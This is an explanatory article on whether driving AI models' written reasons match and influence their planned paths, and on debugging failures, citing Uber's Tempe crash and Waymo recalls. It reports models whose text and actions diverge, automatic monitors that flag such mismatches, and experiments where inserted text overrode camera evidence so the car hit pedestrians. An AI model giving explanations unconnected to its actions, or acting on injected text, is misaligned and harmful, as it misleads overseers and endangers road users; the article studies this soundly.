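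To give a reason, a model must know which objects matter as well as which are present. Chembu and colleagues tested whether models can tell which ones matter. In one of their examples, a car drives through a green light past a pedestrian at a crossing and a parked car. The green light is a reason to drive on, the pedestrian would be a reason to stop if they stepped out, and the parked car is irrelevant. The researchers wrote 7,285 questions of this kind about real scenes, most with yes-or-no answers. Guessing would get about 46% right. The best of 13 models got 70.6%, and four did worse than chance.

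Ten of the 13 models were driving VLAs, and the other three were general-purpose models. When Chembu and colleagues compared driving models with the general-purpose models they were built on, the driving models scored between 2 and 34 percentage points lower. They attribute the size of the loss to the training rewards, not to the model's size or architecture. Adapting a foundation model to driving can evidently remove some of the understanding that made its explanations attractive.

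### Does the path do what the text states?

Mayumu and colleagues report that in 37.9% of cases where Alpamayo-R1's text announced a stop, the path didn't include one. Part of that figure may come from their definition, which counted a stop only if the car was moving at less than 0.5 metres per second at the end of the 6.4-second path. A car doing 10 metres per second that brakes gently for a distant red light, at 1 m/s², would still be doing 3.6 metres per second by then, so it would count as having failed to stop.

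Their overall consistency figure of 48.3% has a similar problem. They rated 53.3% of the outputs, about 160, as having low consistency, but they describe only 78 mismatches between text and path. Most of the other low scores probably came from texts where the keyword search found no action to check.

Yu and colleagues again relied on human judgement to check whether each path carried out the manoeuvre described in its text. Of the 100 paths paired with reliable texts from Alpamayo 1.5, 26 did not. For example, a path might stay in its lane when the text described a lane change, or only slow down when the text described a full stop. Since these texts were correct and safe to follow, a mismatch means the path departed from a good plan. Seven of the 26 mismatched paths were dangerous (27%), compared with 2 of the 74 that matched (3%).

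That difference suggests that a mismatch between the text and the path can serve as an alarm, even if the text isn't the real reason. Yu and colleagues built three kinds of automatic monitor to detect mismatches. The first used fixed rules modelled on Nvidia's agreement reward. The second gave the text and the path's coordinates to an AI model, which scored how well they matched. The third also used a detailed map to tell the AI model where the path lay relative to the lane. The team tried four AI models as judges, including Jev 1.14, which outputs probabilities instead of text, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

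| Monitor | Mismatches caught (of 26) | False alarms (of 74) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 9 | 13 |
| Opus 5.5, coordinates only | 18 | 15 |
| Opus 5.5, with lane position | 21 | 4 |
| Jev 1.14, coordinates only | 21 | 28 |
| Jev 1.14, with lane position | 23 | 22 |

The inaccuracy of fixed rules could also affect training. If Nvidia's reward is about as inaccurate as this copy of it, training often rewarded mismatches and penalised good matches, and agreement rose from 0.62 to 0.85 partly because the model got better at satisfying the rule. However, Yu and colleagues reconstructed the rules from Nvidia's description, so the original may be more accurate.

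Used as a safety device, the best monitor flagged 7 of the 9 dangerous paths, but also 18 of the 91 safe ones. It could not be expected to catch the other two dangerous paths, because they matched their text exactly. Speed is another obstacle, because Alpamayo plans ten times a second. Of the judges that Yu and colleagues timed, only Jev came close to keeping up, at about a tenth of a second per check, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash needed almost four seconds.

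Yu and colleagues tried requiring two alarms in a row, using a small open model as the judge. The share of alarms that were correct rose from 58% to 88%, but the share of mismatches caught fell from 88% to 60%. All these figures also depend on first removing the unreliable texts, which they did by hand. A car on the road would need an automatic way to do it.

### Left, right and bends in the road

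One result suggests that Alpamayo's text is almost useless as a description of its steering. Manalu and colleagues selected the outputs whose text stated a move to the left or right, and checked whether the path ended on that side of its starting line. It did in 71 of 155 cases for Alpamayo 1.5 and 59 of 121 for Alpamayo-R1, which is about what chance would produce.

Yu and colleagues give a reason to doubt this measurement. In one of their scenes, the road bent to the right and the text was "Nudge left due to the trash bin encroaching into our lane." The car did move left within the lane, from 0.96 metres right of centre to 0.54 metres left of it, but because of the bend its path ended 6.58 metres to the right of its initial heading. A monitor with only the raw coordinates flagged the path as a mismatch, while one with lane positions accepted it.

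Even a gentle bend is enough to cause this. On a curve of radius $R$, a car that follows the road for a distance $d$ ends up about

$$\frac{d^2}{2R}$$

to the side of its original heading. At 10 metres per second, a 6.4-second path covers 64 metres. On a curve with a radius of 500 metres, the road alone carries the car 4.1 metres sideways. If the car also nudges 1.5 metres to the left on a right-hand bend, it still ends 2.6 metres to the right.

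Manalu and colleagues judged the side of a nudge by where the path ended, and they describe no correction for the shape of the road. If roads bend left and right about equally often, a model that carried out every nudge perfectly could still score close to 50% on their test. Yu and colleagues' results suggest that this problem is common. Adding lane positions removed false alarms on 21 paths. On 16 of these, the sideways movement measured from the lane differed by at least a metre from the movement measured from the car's original heading.

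Bends alone don't explain why Manalu and colleagues also found that the typical endpoints of "left" and "right" paths were only 0.01 metres apart for Alpamayo 1.5. If bends affected both groups equally, paths that nudged left should still end further left on average. But a car that moves out around a parked van usually moves back, and 64 metres is enough to do both, so the endpoint would not show the nudge.

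For comparison, Manalu and colleagues tested AutoVLA on the same recordings, and its path ended on the stated side in 66 of 74 cases. On another dataset, its "left" and "right" paths ended about 7 metres apart, which is more like a turn at a junction than a nudge. The endpoint test therefore works for large movements, but these results don't show that it works for small ones.

Using recordings from the same source, Mayumu and colleagues report that Alpamayo-R1 carried out 100% of its stated nudges. Their paper gives rules for judging stops, slowing and turns but none for nudges, so the perfect score may reflect a lenient rule. The score of 71 out of 155 doesn't establish that Alpamayo 1.5 steers without regard to its text. Testing that would require measuring the same 155 paths from the middle of the lane, at the furthest point of each movement as well as at its end.

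### Does the text influence the path?

If a model's stated reasons match its planned path, that is only weak evidence that the reasons influenced the path, because both come from the same images. The direct test is to change the text, keep the images the same and see whether the path changes.

Manalu and colleagues did this by editing the model's own text and feeding it back in. Any change of wording might disturb the path slightly, so they also tried a paraphrase with the same meaning and subtracted its effect. The table gives the average distance by which each edit moved the path beyond what the paraphrase did, with the effect of blanking the cameras for scale:

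| Change | Alpamayo 1.5 | Alpamayo-R1 | AutoVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite the decision | 0.64 m | 0.48 m | 0.26 m |
| Negate the decision, using a template | 0.60 m | 0.10 m | 0.04 m |
| Insert a decision from another scene | 0.48 m | 0.07 m | 0.11 m |
| Replace the text with dots | 0.10 m | 0.03 m | 0.44 m |
| Delete the text | 0.01 m | 0.22 m | 0.67 m |
| Blank the cameras | 3.28 m | 3.24 m | 2.58 m |

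AutoVLA's path depended more on whether there was any text than on what the text meant. In contrast, all three changes of meaning moved Alpamayo 1.5's path, while deleting the text did almost nothing. The largest effect was 19% as large as that of blanking the cameras. Manalu and colleagues conclude that the text and the driving are only weakly connected.

The text may still influence the model, even though deleting it has a tiny effect. The text and the images normally point to the same action, so deleting the text may change as little as removing the red light did when the car in front was also braking. The text's influence becomes visible only when it conflicts with the images.

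Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *VLADriveBench*, created such conflicts in the CARLA driving simulator and reached a different conclusion about Alpamayo 1.5. On an empty road, they replaced the model's text with a reason to brake for a car that wasn't there. This shortened the planned distance over the next two seconds by an average of 0.39 metres. Text about a pedestrian shortened it by 0.35 metres, and text calling for acceleration lengthened it by 0.08 metres. As a control, they removed the model's own text and reinserted it by the same method, which changed nothing.

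The researchers then let the model drive, inserting the same kind of text at every step. When the text was about a stopped car, the model's car had travelled 20.1 metres less after 5.9 seconds than it otherwise would have.

They also tried the reverse, placing a real obstacle on the road and inserting text saying that the road was clear and the car should accelerate. The car always stopped without the inserted text, but with it the car hit a pedestrian standing near the kerb in four of four trials and a pedestrian in the middle of the lane in three of four. The text had no effect when the obstacle was a stopped car blocking the lane. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that text can override the images when the obstacle is inconspicuous but not when it dominates the view.

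Their results for another model, ORION, show why agreement is a poor substitute for this test. ORION's text and driving agreed more often than Alpamayo's. But when they took a text that made ORION brake and shuffled its words into nonsense, the nonsense had the same effect. Filling the same space by repeating the word "depicts" had almost twice the effect. ORION's text influenced its driving, but not through its meaning, so the text couldn't have explained the driving.

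### Why the studies reach different conclusions

Two studies of Alpamayo 1.5 differ more in their conclusions than in their measurements. Manalu and colleagues found that a changed decision moved the path by up to 0.64 metres on average. They called the effect small because they compared it with blanking the cameras, which is a severe standard, since a model without cameras can't even follow the road. Nguyen and colleagues found a shift of up to 0.39 metres at the two-second mark and called it large because they compared it with its own variation from step to step. By that measure, a small shift counts as large if it happens reliably.

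Neither comparison shows whether the car did what the new text stated. Rewriting the decision moved the end of Alpamayo 1.5's path by 2.1 metres on average. A shift of about that size may be full compliance if the edit changes "nudge left" to "nudge right". But if the edit changes "keep speed" to "stop", a car that starts at 10 metres per second and brakes at 2 m/s² should end 39 metres short of where it would have been. Without separate figures for steering and braking, the average could combine good compliance in one with very little in the other.

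The test method matters more. Manalu and colleagues tested in open loop, so each edit affected only one plan. In Nguyen and colleagues' closed-loop test, the slowing could build up from one plan to the next. A steady deceleration that shortens the distance travelled by 0.39 metres in two seconds would shorten it by only about 3.4 metres in 5.9 seconds, so most of the 20.1 metres must have come from something else. Feedback is the likely cause. The car's recent motion is one of the model's inputs, so slowing may by itself lead to more slowing.

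But the closed-loop test is more extreme than normal driving, because the inserted text never changed, whereas a model that writes its own text can correct a mistake a tenth of a second later. The CARLA simulator probably exaggerated the effect too, because its images are artificial and Nvidia trained Alpamayo on real ones. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that this difference weakened the influence of the images, and they describe their effect sizes as upper bounds.

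Chembu and colleagues asked models to plan a path under a changed assumption, for example that a green light had been red. Some models overreacted, and others planned almost the same path as before. Across models, skill at answering causal questions had no statistical relationship with the accuracy of these paths. This result compares models with one another, so it can't establish whether the text that one model writes affects that model's path. Chembu's group also put the changed assumption in the question, where it contradicted the images, whereas Manalu's and Nguyen's groups altered the model's own reasoning.

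On balance, there is good evidence that the meaning of Alpamayo 1.5's text somewhat influences its path, that the images usually have more influence, and that the text matters most when the visual evidence is weak. In Nguyen and colleagues' open-loop tests, the text's influence was three to five times weaker in Alpamayo-R1. They attribute the difference to reinforcement learning, but they also note that 1.5 has a stronger vision-language model and more training data, which may explain part of the difference.

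Even a sentence that influences the path may not give the real reason. The model might write "Slow down for the pedestrian" because it has detected brake lights, which often appear alongside pedestrians in the training data. The sentence would then help slow the car, but the brake lights would be the original cause. Erasing the pedestrian from the images would help detect this. Manalu and colleagues found that the text changed appropriately after such edits, but the path didn't always follow the new text. In one case the text switched from a nudge to the right to a nudge to the left, but the path stayed about the same. They don't report how often this happened.

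When Mayumu and colleagues blurred and partly covered the front camera's view, Alpamayo-R1's path changed while its text stayed the same in 14.3% of cases. However, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) found in *Lost in Fog* that paths shifted 5.3 times as much when the text also changed as when it stayed the same.

### Training for faithfulness

Foutter and colleagues tried to train a planner to give better reasons. Their planner writes a description of the scene, a justification and a decision, and then produces a path. They checked five links: whether the description fits the scene, the justification fits the description, the decision fits the justification, and the path fits both the decision and the justification. They checked the path against the justification too because a path can match a decision such as "yield" without doing what the justification calls for.

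A critic called Pinocchio scored these links during training. To create it, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro first labelled a large set of examples as consistent or inconsistent. Its labels agreed with the majority of human annotators 87% to 95% of the time, depending on the link. A smaller model then learned to reproduce the labels with 87% accuracy. During reinforcement learning, the planner received rewards for following the human driver's path and for producing outputs that the critic rated consistent.

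They trained on American roads and tested on about 20,000 scenes from Germany:

| Training | All five links hold | Description fits scene | Path fits justification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 27.7% | 48.0% | 43.2% |
| Reward for path accuracy | 43.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% |
| Reward from a judge comparing text with a reference | 57.5% | 76.9% | 64.8% |
| Reward from Pinocchio | 61.4% | 69.2% | 71.1% |

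Pinocchio raised overall consistency by 18 percentage points compared with rewarding path accuracy alone, but path error was about 4% higher. Its gain over the judge, which resembles Nvidia's method of grading text, was only about 4 points. Pinocchio's planner did what it had written more often than with the judge, but described the scene correctly less often. The test also favoured Pinocchio somewhat, because Gemini scored the results and had also labelled the critic's training data.

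In the most demanding test, Foutter and colleagues painted a hazard, such as a falling cyclist or a fire on the road, into each of 66 scenes. A planner passed if its text and its path both responded to the hazard, and for the same reason. Their planner passed in five scenes (7.6%) and Alpamayo 1.5 in three (4.6%). They describe this as a 1.6-fold improvement, but a difference of two scenes could easily be chance. The finding that both planners rarely passed is more reliable. In one scene with a cyclist, Alpamayo's text described yielding, but its path steered without slowing down.

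Foutter and colleagues acknowledge that a planner could pass all five checks and still compute its path without using the text. By their strictest definition, a planner is faithful only if changing its stated decision from "keep lane" to "turn right" makes the car turn right, even when the images call for staying in the lane. An engineer could trust such a planner's explanations much more, but the car would also act on every mistaken sentence, as Alpamayo 1.5 did when it hit the pedestrian near the kerb. Nguyen and colleagues therefore suggest either catching false statements before they reach the part that computes the path, or limiting how much the text can influence decisions that affect safety.

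## After a failure, how do engineers find the cause?

A model's written reason may not be the real one, so engineers investigating a crash have to work from the recording of the drive. With a modular pipeline, they can use the recording to trace the failure to a rule that a programmer wrote. The best-known example is the investigation of Elaine Herzberg's death in Tempe, Arizona, on March 18, 2018.

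### The log from Tempe

A Volvo running Uber's experimental driving system hit Herzberg as she crossed a road in the evening, away from a crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash and published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

Radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, and the system first classified her as a vehicle (Fortune, 2019). It then changed the label several times. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reports that each time the label changed, the software treated her as a new object with no earlier positions, so it could not tell that she was moving into the car's path. When it labelled her as an unknown object, it assumed she was standing still.

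The system recognised an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact, according to Smart Cities Dive. But Uber's engineers had added a feature called action suppression, which held back hard braking in case the alarm was false. Emergency braking began only 0.2 seconds before impact, according to PBL's commentary on a system-safety mailing list, *NTSB report on Über fatal accident in Tempe*. The car hit the pedestrian at 39 miles per hour, or about 17 metres per second.

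The log therefore pointed to several separate faults. The software lost an object's history when its label changed, assumed that unknown objects don't move, and delayed braking in a real emergency. Engineers had written each of these rules, so they could change any one of them and rerun the recorded data to see what the car would have done.

The log could not show why the rules existed. The NTSB found that Uber's design did not account for jaywalking pedestrians, and PBL argues that a proper hazard analysis would have caught the unsuitable object categories. The NTSB determined, however, that the probable cause was the human operator's failure to monitor the road and the system while distracted by a phone. It listed Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks as a contributing factor.

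### From a failed drive to a line of code

Software can now do much of this search. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Fault Localization for Autonomous Driving Systems*, describe a real bug in Apollo, Baidu's open-source modular system. A car had plenty of room to overtake a nearly stationary vehicle but stayed behind it. The log showed that the prediction component wrongly expected the other vehicle to move into the way. That component has over 29,000 lines of code, and the fault was in a single condition. Put in plain words, the programmers changed it like this:

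```
before:  discard a predicted path if the vehicle is close
after:   discard a predicted path if the vehicle is close
         and the path changes lane
```

The rule was supposed to stop the car from treating every nearby vehicle as if it might change lanes. As written, it also discarded the correct prediction, in which the vehicle stayed where it was.

Zheng and colleagues built HINT, a tool that uses language models in two stages to trace a failure to the faulty code. It first reconstructs the traffic scene from the log and tests hypotheses about which component caused the failure. A component can produce bad output just because it received bad input, so HINT looks for the one where the error started. Within that component, it uses the design documents to infer what each step should do, and separately uses the code to infer what the step actually does. It then ranks the steps by how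 much the two differ. On real bugs, HINT's five highest-ranked candidates included the faulty class (a unit of code) 77.8% of the time.

Explaining a failure is harder than locating it, even when people can read the code. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (Seegers, Kneissl and colleagues, November 2026) describes a similar tool for Volvo's driverless mining trucks. The tool starts from several gigabytes of recordings and a brief ticket, which may give the wrong time or a mistaken theory. Several language-model analysts then work separately, and only one is given the ticket filer's theory.

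The researchers tested the tool on 12 past incidents for which they already knew the fix. Its top three hypotheses included the faulty file in 10 cases, compared with 8 for a single analyst. The tool's median cost was $8.69, compared with $0.94 for the single analyst. One human expert accepted an explanation in only 4 of the 12 cases, while another did so in 9. In three cases, the tool found the right place in the code, but neither expert accepted any of its explanations. With so few incidents, the difference between 10 and 8 could be due to chance. The disagreement between the experts is more informative, because it arose even though both were judging explanations of ordinary software against a known fix.

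### What a network takes away

An end-to-end model also runs on code, but most of that code only multiplies and adds numbers. The code may be free of bugs even if the model drives into pedestrians, because the model's behaviour depends on billions of weights that no programmer chose.

Shaw, Pennada and colleagues (2026) surveyed debugging research in *A Systematic Mapping Study on the Debugging of Autonomous Driving Systems* but excluded end-to-end systems. They regard these systems as black boxes and consider debugging them much the same as analysing any other neural network. They also point out that many existing debugging techniques need access to separate modules.

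Some standard debugging methods don't work on neural networks. One ranks pieces of code by how often they run in failing tests compared with passing ones, but in a typical network every weight takes part in every decision, so all the weights would get the same rank. HINT's comparison of purpose and behaviour also fails, because no document states what each weight is for.

Engineers can still use a method called *delta debugging* on driving models, because it works on the input. Programmers repeat a failing test with parts of the input removed and keep only the parts needed to make the program fail, which leaves a much smaller test. For a driving model, the input is a street scene, and the parts are its vehicles, people, lighting and weather.

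### Changing one thing at a time

Suppose the pedestrian in the kerb scene steps out beside a parked delivery van at dusk, and the car brakes too late. Engineers first replay the log by feeding the recorded sensor data to the exact version of the model that was driving. If the new plan differs from the original, the replay is missing something. It may only be missing the random values from which a model such as Alpamayo starts each path, so engineers have to save those values or run every scene many times.

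A plain replay is an open-loop test, so it can't show what would have happened if the car had braked earlier. The engineers therefore rebuild the scene in a simulator and change one element at a time. These invented results show how the search might go:

| Scene | Runs in which the car braked in time (of 20) |
|---|---|
| As recorded | 2 |
| Oncoming car removed | 3 |
| Daylight instead of dusk | 4 |
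| Van removed | 19 |
| Van replaced by a hedge of the same size | 18 |

The oncoming car and the light hardly matter, but the van does. The model must be responding to something about the van other than how much it hides, because the self-driving car still brakes in time when the hedge hides the pedestrian just as much.

The table is useful, but it shows only when the model fails, not why. The model's image-processing layers may merge a person in front of a van with the van. Or the model may have learned not to brake because most people beside vans in the training recordings were unloading parcels, and the human drivers rarely braked for them. The developer would need more varied pictures of people in front of vans to fix the first problem, and recordings in which people step out and drivers brake to fix the second. The table fits both explanations, so engineers would have to use probes or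 activation patching to choose between them. If no single change had made the car brake in time, they would also have had to try combinations of changes.

### How far to trust a simulated replay

At a minimum, the model must also fail in the unedited reconstruction. If it brakes in time there, the simulator has lost whatever caused the failure, and experiments in it can't identify the cause. Reproducing the failure doesn't prove the reconstruction is accurate, because the model might brake late for a different reason. For example, it might brake late in the reconstruction because the simulated pedestrian looks blurred, when the van caused the late braking on the real road.

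Li Auto, a Chinese carmaker, has a simulator based on *Gaussian splatting*, which represents a street as a cloud of small coloured blobs fitted to the recorded images. The simulator can then draw the street from slightly different positions, but the result is less reliable farther from the path the car drove. If the new plan swerves two metres to the left, the simulator has to draw the far side of the van, which the cameras may never have recorded.

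The recording doesn't show how other road users would have reacted if the car had behaved differently. The real pedestrian may have hurried because the car wasn't slowing down, so if the simulated car brakes early, the pedestrian should perhaps walk more slowly. Engineers have to replay the original movement or use a model of how pedestrians behave, and either could change the result.

A generative network can create missing views and whole new scenes, but their realism is hard to measure. *CorrectAD* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a study by Westlake University and Li Auto, tested several video generators partly by how well an object detector worked on their output. The study's own generator, DriveSora, scored 36.58, and the next best scored 35.79. The comparison includes no score for real video, so it doesn't show how close any generator's output comes to it.

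Comparing two versions of a simulated scene is usually more reliable than relying on a single result, because flaws in the simulated road surface or lighting affect both versions. If the car brakes in time in 2 of 20 runs with the van and 19 of 20 without it, that is fairly good evidence that the van contributes to the failure, even if the simulator is imperfect. It isn't evidence that the car would brake in time on 95% of real streets without vans. For an important finding, engineers can repeat the comparison with real objects on a test track, much as Motional's team did when they removed the traffic cone.

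### Grouping the failures

A company rarely retrains a large model because of one failure. Engineers first collect similar cases, partly to see whether the failure is part of a pattern or a one-off.

Ma and colleagues automated this step. Experts wrote descriptions of why a sample of planned paths had ended in collisions, a language model reduced each description to keywords, and an algorithm sorted the keywords into clusters. With $y$ as a keyword entry, $s_k$ as the centre of cluster $k$, and $d$ as the distance between two entries, the rule was

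$$S_k = \{\,y : d(y, s_k) \le d(y, s_j) \text{ for every other cluster } j\,\}$$

Each entry joins the cluster with the nearest centre. A vision-language model then assigns new failures to these categories.

The distances here are between descriptions, so two failures on rainy nights will probably land in the same cluster, even if the model missed a pedestrian in one and misjudged its own speed in the other. The van problem might be split between "rain" and "dense traffic". A company can use these clusters to see which kinds of scene need attention, but it can't rely on them to separate one internal fault from another.

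### Tracing a decision to its training examples

Engineers also want to know which training recordings led the model to brake late. They could delete one recording, retrain the model and see what changes, but repeating this for millions of recordings would take too much computation. *Influence functions*, a technique from statistics, estimate the effect of removing a recording without retraining the model.

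Let $\theta$ be the model's weights after training on $n$ examples, $L(z)$ its loss on one example $z$, and $B$ the braking it plans in the failed scene. If the developer had left $z$ out, the braking would have changed by approximately

$$\Delta B \approx \frac{1}{n}\, \nabla_\theta B^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(z)$$

The last term, $\nabla_\theta L(z)$, is how much the loss on the example changes with each weight, and $\nabla_\theta B$ is how much the braking changes. The Hessian, $H$, is a table of how sharply the average loss curves for each pair of weights. In directions where it curves steeply, moving the weights would quickly raise the average loss, so a single example has little effect.

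Suppose a model has one weight, its braking for a pedestrian at the kerb, and was trained on four drivers who braked at 4, 4, 4 and 0 m/s². If the loss is half the squared error, training settles on the average, 3. Here $H$ and $\nabla_\theta B$ are both 1, and the gradient for the driver who didn't brake is 3 − 0 = 3. The formula predicts that removing this driver would raise braking by 3/4 to 3.75, but retraining would raise it to 4. The estimate is too low because the formula assumes that removing an example is a tiny change, and this driver is a quarter of the training set. With millions of examples, this particular error almost vanishes.

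Other difficulties grow with the size of the model. For 10 billion weights, the Hessian has $10^{20}$ entries, which would fill about 200 million terabytes at two bytes each, so engineers have to use approximations that never form the full matrix. They also need a gradient for every training example. For Li Auto's in-house training set of 3 million scenes, this takes roughly as much computation as training on the whole set once.

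The mathematics also assumes that training has reached the bottom of a bowl-shaped loss. Developers often stop training earlier, and a large network usually has many directions in which the weights can change without affecting the loss. The curvature in those directions is zero, so $H^{-1}$ doesn't exist. Engineers therefore adjust $H$ to make it invertible, and the ranking of examples can depend on the adjustment. In reinforcement learning, the model's own driving also produces the later examples, so removing an early one would have changed those that followed.

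Even if the calculation works, the list may not reveal the cause. Ten thousand recordings of people unloading vans might together have caused the late braking without any one of them ranking near the top. And if the model began as another company's foundation model, the driving company may not have the original training data, in which case it can't trace any part of the cause that lies in that data.

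### CorrectAD closes the loop

Most companies take the simpler approach of finding recordings that resemble the failure, adding more of them to the training data and retraining the model. Ma and colleagues describe the usual routine, in which a product manager writes a request for data and another team collects and labels it. This can take weeks and cost thousands of dollars per scenario.

CorrectAD replaces the manager and the data team with software. It starts with *failure cases*, which are training scenes where the planned path would have hit a vehicle, pedestrian or barrier. A vision-language model receives the scene with the driving model's detections, predictions and planned path drawn on it. It then picks a category of cause and writes a description. The system turns the description into a request and finds existing scenes with similar captions. DriveSora generates new videos from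 the captions and object layouts of those scenes. The developers then train the driving model further on the old and new data together, and the cycle repeats.

Ma and colleagues report that after three rounds, CorrectAD had corrected 62.5% of failure cases on nuScenes and 49.8% on Li Auto's own, harder data. On nuScenes, the collision rate fell by 39% for the driving model UniAD, from 0.31% to 0.19%, but by only 9% for VAD, from 0.22% to 0.20%. The abstract also gives a 27% cut in collisions on Li Auto's data, but the main results for that data list no collision rate. They show the average path error falling by 27%, from 0.85 to 0.62 metres, so the abstract's figure may refer to path error instead.

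The researchers trained UniAD with different kinds of extra data to see which part of the system helped. For comparison, they rebuilt AIDE, an earlier method that retrieves similar scenes from the existing data.

| Extra training data | Path error | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.03 m | 0.31% |
| Random duplicates | 1.09 m | 0.35% |
| Generated videos, no cause analysis | 1.06 m | 0.31% |
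| Cause analysis, no generated videos | 1.03 m | 0.29% |
| Similar scenes retrieved by AIDE | 1.02 m | 0.28% |
| Cause analysis and generated videos | 0.98 m | 0.19% |

Adding generated videos to the data greatly reduced the collision rate when the system targeted them at the failures, but otherwise left it unchanged.

### Does a successful retraining show that the cause was found?

The table is weaker evidence that CorrectAD's stated causes are right. Without generated videos, its cause analysis did no better than AIDE's retrieval of similar scenes. The researchers could have tested the causes by generating videos that matched the failed scenes in weather, traffic and layout, without using any explanation. If collisions had fallen as far, the explanations would have been unnecessary.

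One of the paper's own examples gives a reason for doubt. A planned path crossed another object's position in a recording, which counted as a collision. An expert, CorrectAD and a simpler baseline all attributed the collision to rain that had made the road slippery. The car never drove the planned path, so a slippery road could not have been the cause, though poor visibility in the rain might have misled the planner. Extra training on rainy scenes could still fix the problem, even though the explanation was wrong.

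Ma and colleagues scored the explanations by how close their wording was to the experts'. CorrectAD's explanations were closer than the baseline's, with a distance of 3.49 against 4.72. If the expert also guessed from the scene, a close match shows only that the two guesses agree. Ma and colleagues call this use of vision-language models exploratory.

A stricter approach is to use each explanation to predict the effect of retraining before doing it. In the van example, suppose the engineers add recordings of people who stand in front of vans without crossing. If the model had been failing to distinguish people from vans, these recordings should help it detect the next person who steps out. If it had learned that people beside vans stay put, they should make it brake even later. A developer that adds every sort of van scene at once will probably get a better car, but won't learn which explanation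 was true. It will also have to check that the new version hasn't become worse elsewhere.

Developers can still trace some failures to a line of code if they write part of the system as code. *AgentMoT* (Huang, Chua and colleagues, 2026) combines three learned ways of planning a path with a library of coded skills, such as yielding to an emergency vehicle. After a failed simulation, OpenAI's GPT judges whether the model chose badly or a skill worked badly. A coding agent repairs faulty skills, and the researchers review its changes, while the learned parts that make the choices get more training. In tests without the skills, 61 of 139 routes had at least one failure, and on 32 of those all three learned planners had failed at some point. The coded skills are for hard cases like these.

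### Waymo's recall reports

A company that recalls a vehicle in the United States must describe the defect and the remedy to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Waymo's 2026 reports therefore offer a rare public view of how a developer explains failures in a largely learned system. The "Description of the cause" field on NHTSA's form is blank in both of the reports discussed next.

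NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (May 2026) covers 3,791 vehicles. On April 20, an empty Waymo car on a 40 mph road detected flood water that it might not be able to cross, and drove on at reduced speed. The report describes the defect as a car that "may slow but not stop". That is a behaviour, not a cause, but it narrows the search. The car had detected the water, so the fault must lie in how it responded. Waymo's readable outputs presumably helped to establish that. The report doesn't explain why the system slowed the car instead of stopping it. The interim remedy restricted where and in what weather the cars drive.

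NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (July 2026) comes closer to explaining why the cars failed. In April, Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into freeway construction zones in six events. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. Waymo attributed this behaviour to "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards", failing to recognise the construction zone, or both.

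A car has a perception problem if it doesn't recognise the construction zone, and a planning problem if it recognises the zone but enters anyway to avoid something else. The "and/or" doesn't specify how many cars had each problem. The remedy addressed both with better recognition, a higher priority for construction zones and lower speeds when the car detects that it may be in one. Waymo also gave its remote staff more ability to help. It had stopped freeway driving until it could identify the "root causes", and resumed on June 25.

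*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the problem came back, with eight incidents involving closed freeway lanes between October 1 and November 6 and three more on November 9. Another car briefly used the shoulder to try to pass police who were slowing traffic. California then barred Waymo from the state's freeways, and the company halted freeway trips nationwide. Its new recall covers 4,488 vehicles. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents.

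Eleven incidents in about six weeks, all after the June update, suggest that it missed at least part of the cause. The update may still have helped. The fleet had grown, and without the number of freeway miles driven before and after the update, nobody outside Waymo can calculate whether the incident rate fell. The autumn closures may also have differed from the spring ones in ways that affected the model's behavior.

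Waymo's school-bus recall followed a similar course. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that stopped for a school bus, then set off while the bus's lights were still flashing. It also refers briefly to how the system works, mentioning features that Waymo designed to keep its cars from impeding priority vehicles. Waymo updated the software on November 17, 2025, and said it now handled such situations better than human drivers. But Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Austin's school district counted five more incidents that month, after Waymo said it had made the changes.

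A year later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether that remedy had worked. Most of the known incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished the update, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo responded that it has received no school-bus citations since March 2026, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (2026). That would fit a later improvement, although a car can pass a bus illegally without getting a citation.

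The most specific account is Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), which describes a collision in which a Waymo car followed a police officer's traffic directions until something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Engineers can recreate this condition by hiding a simulated officer for two seconds and then for five. Waymo finished the update addressing this problem on November 6, before it filed the recall.

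A blank cause field could mean that Waymo's engineers don't know the mechanism, or that they know it and the company chose not to publish it. Outsiders can't tell which from the form. At the end of November, Waymo was still working on a remedy for the problem with closed freeway lanes. In the meantime, it was keeping its cars off freeways, which works whether or not anyone has found the cause.

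## How can a fix be checked for new faults elsewhere?

A retrained model can handle the scene that prompted the retraining but fail on another that the previous version handled well. Engineers call the new failure a *regression*. Ordinary software patches cause regressions too, but engineers can usually tell from the patch where to look. When Apollo's programmers corrected one condition in the prediction component, the car's behaviour could change only in scenes where the old and new conditions gave different results. Retraining changes weights used in every decision, so engineers cannot safely skip any group of scenes when testing.

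### How a repair spreads

Suppose a tiny model computes braking, in metres per second squared, by adding up weights: 3 if there is a pedestrian, −3 if there is a parked van, and 0 if it is dusk. A total below zero means no braking. When a pedestrian steps out beside a van at dusk, the total is 0 and the car drives on. Engineers retrain the model on this scene alone, with a target of 3. Raising any of the three weights would reduce the error equally, so training raises each of them by 1:

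| Scene | Braking before | Braking after |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian and van at dusk (the failure) | 0 | 3 |
| Pedestrian in daylight | 3 | 4 |
| Van in daylight | 0 | 0 |
| Empty street at dusk | 0 | 1 |

A repair can fix the original fault but make the car start braking on empty streets at dusk, because nothing in the training scene showed that dusk was irrelevant to braking.

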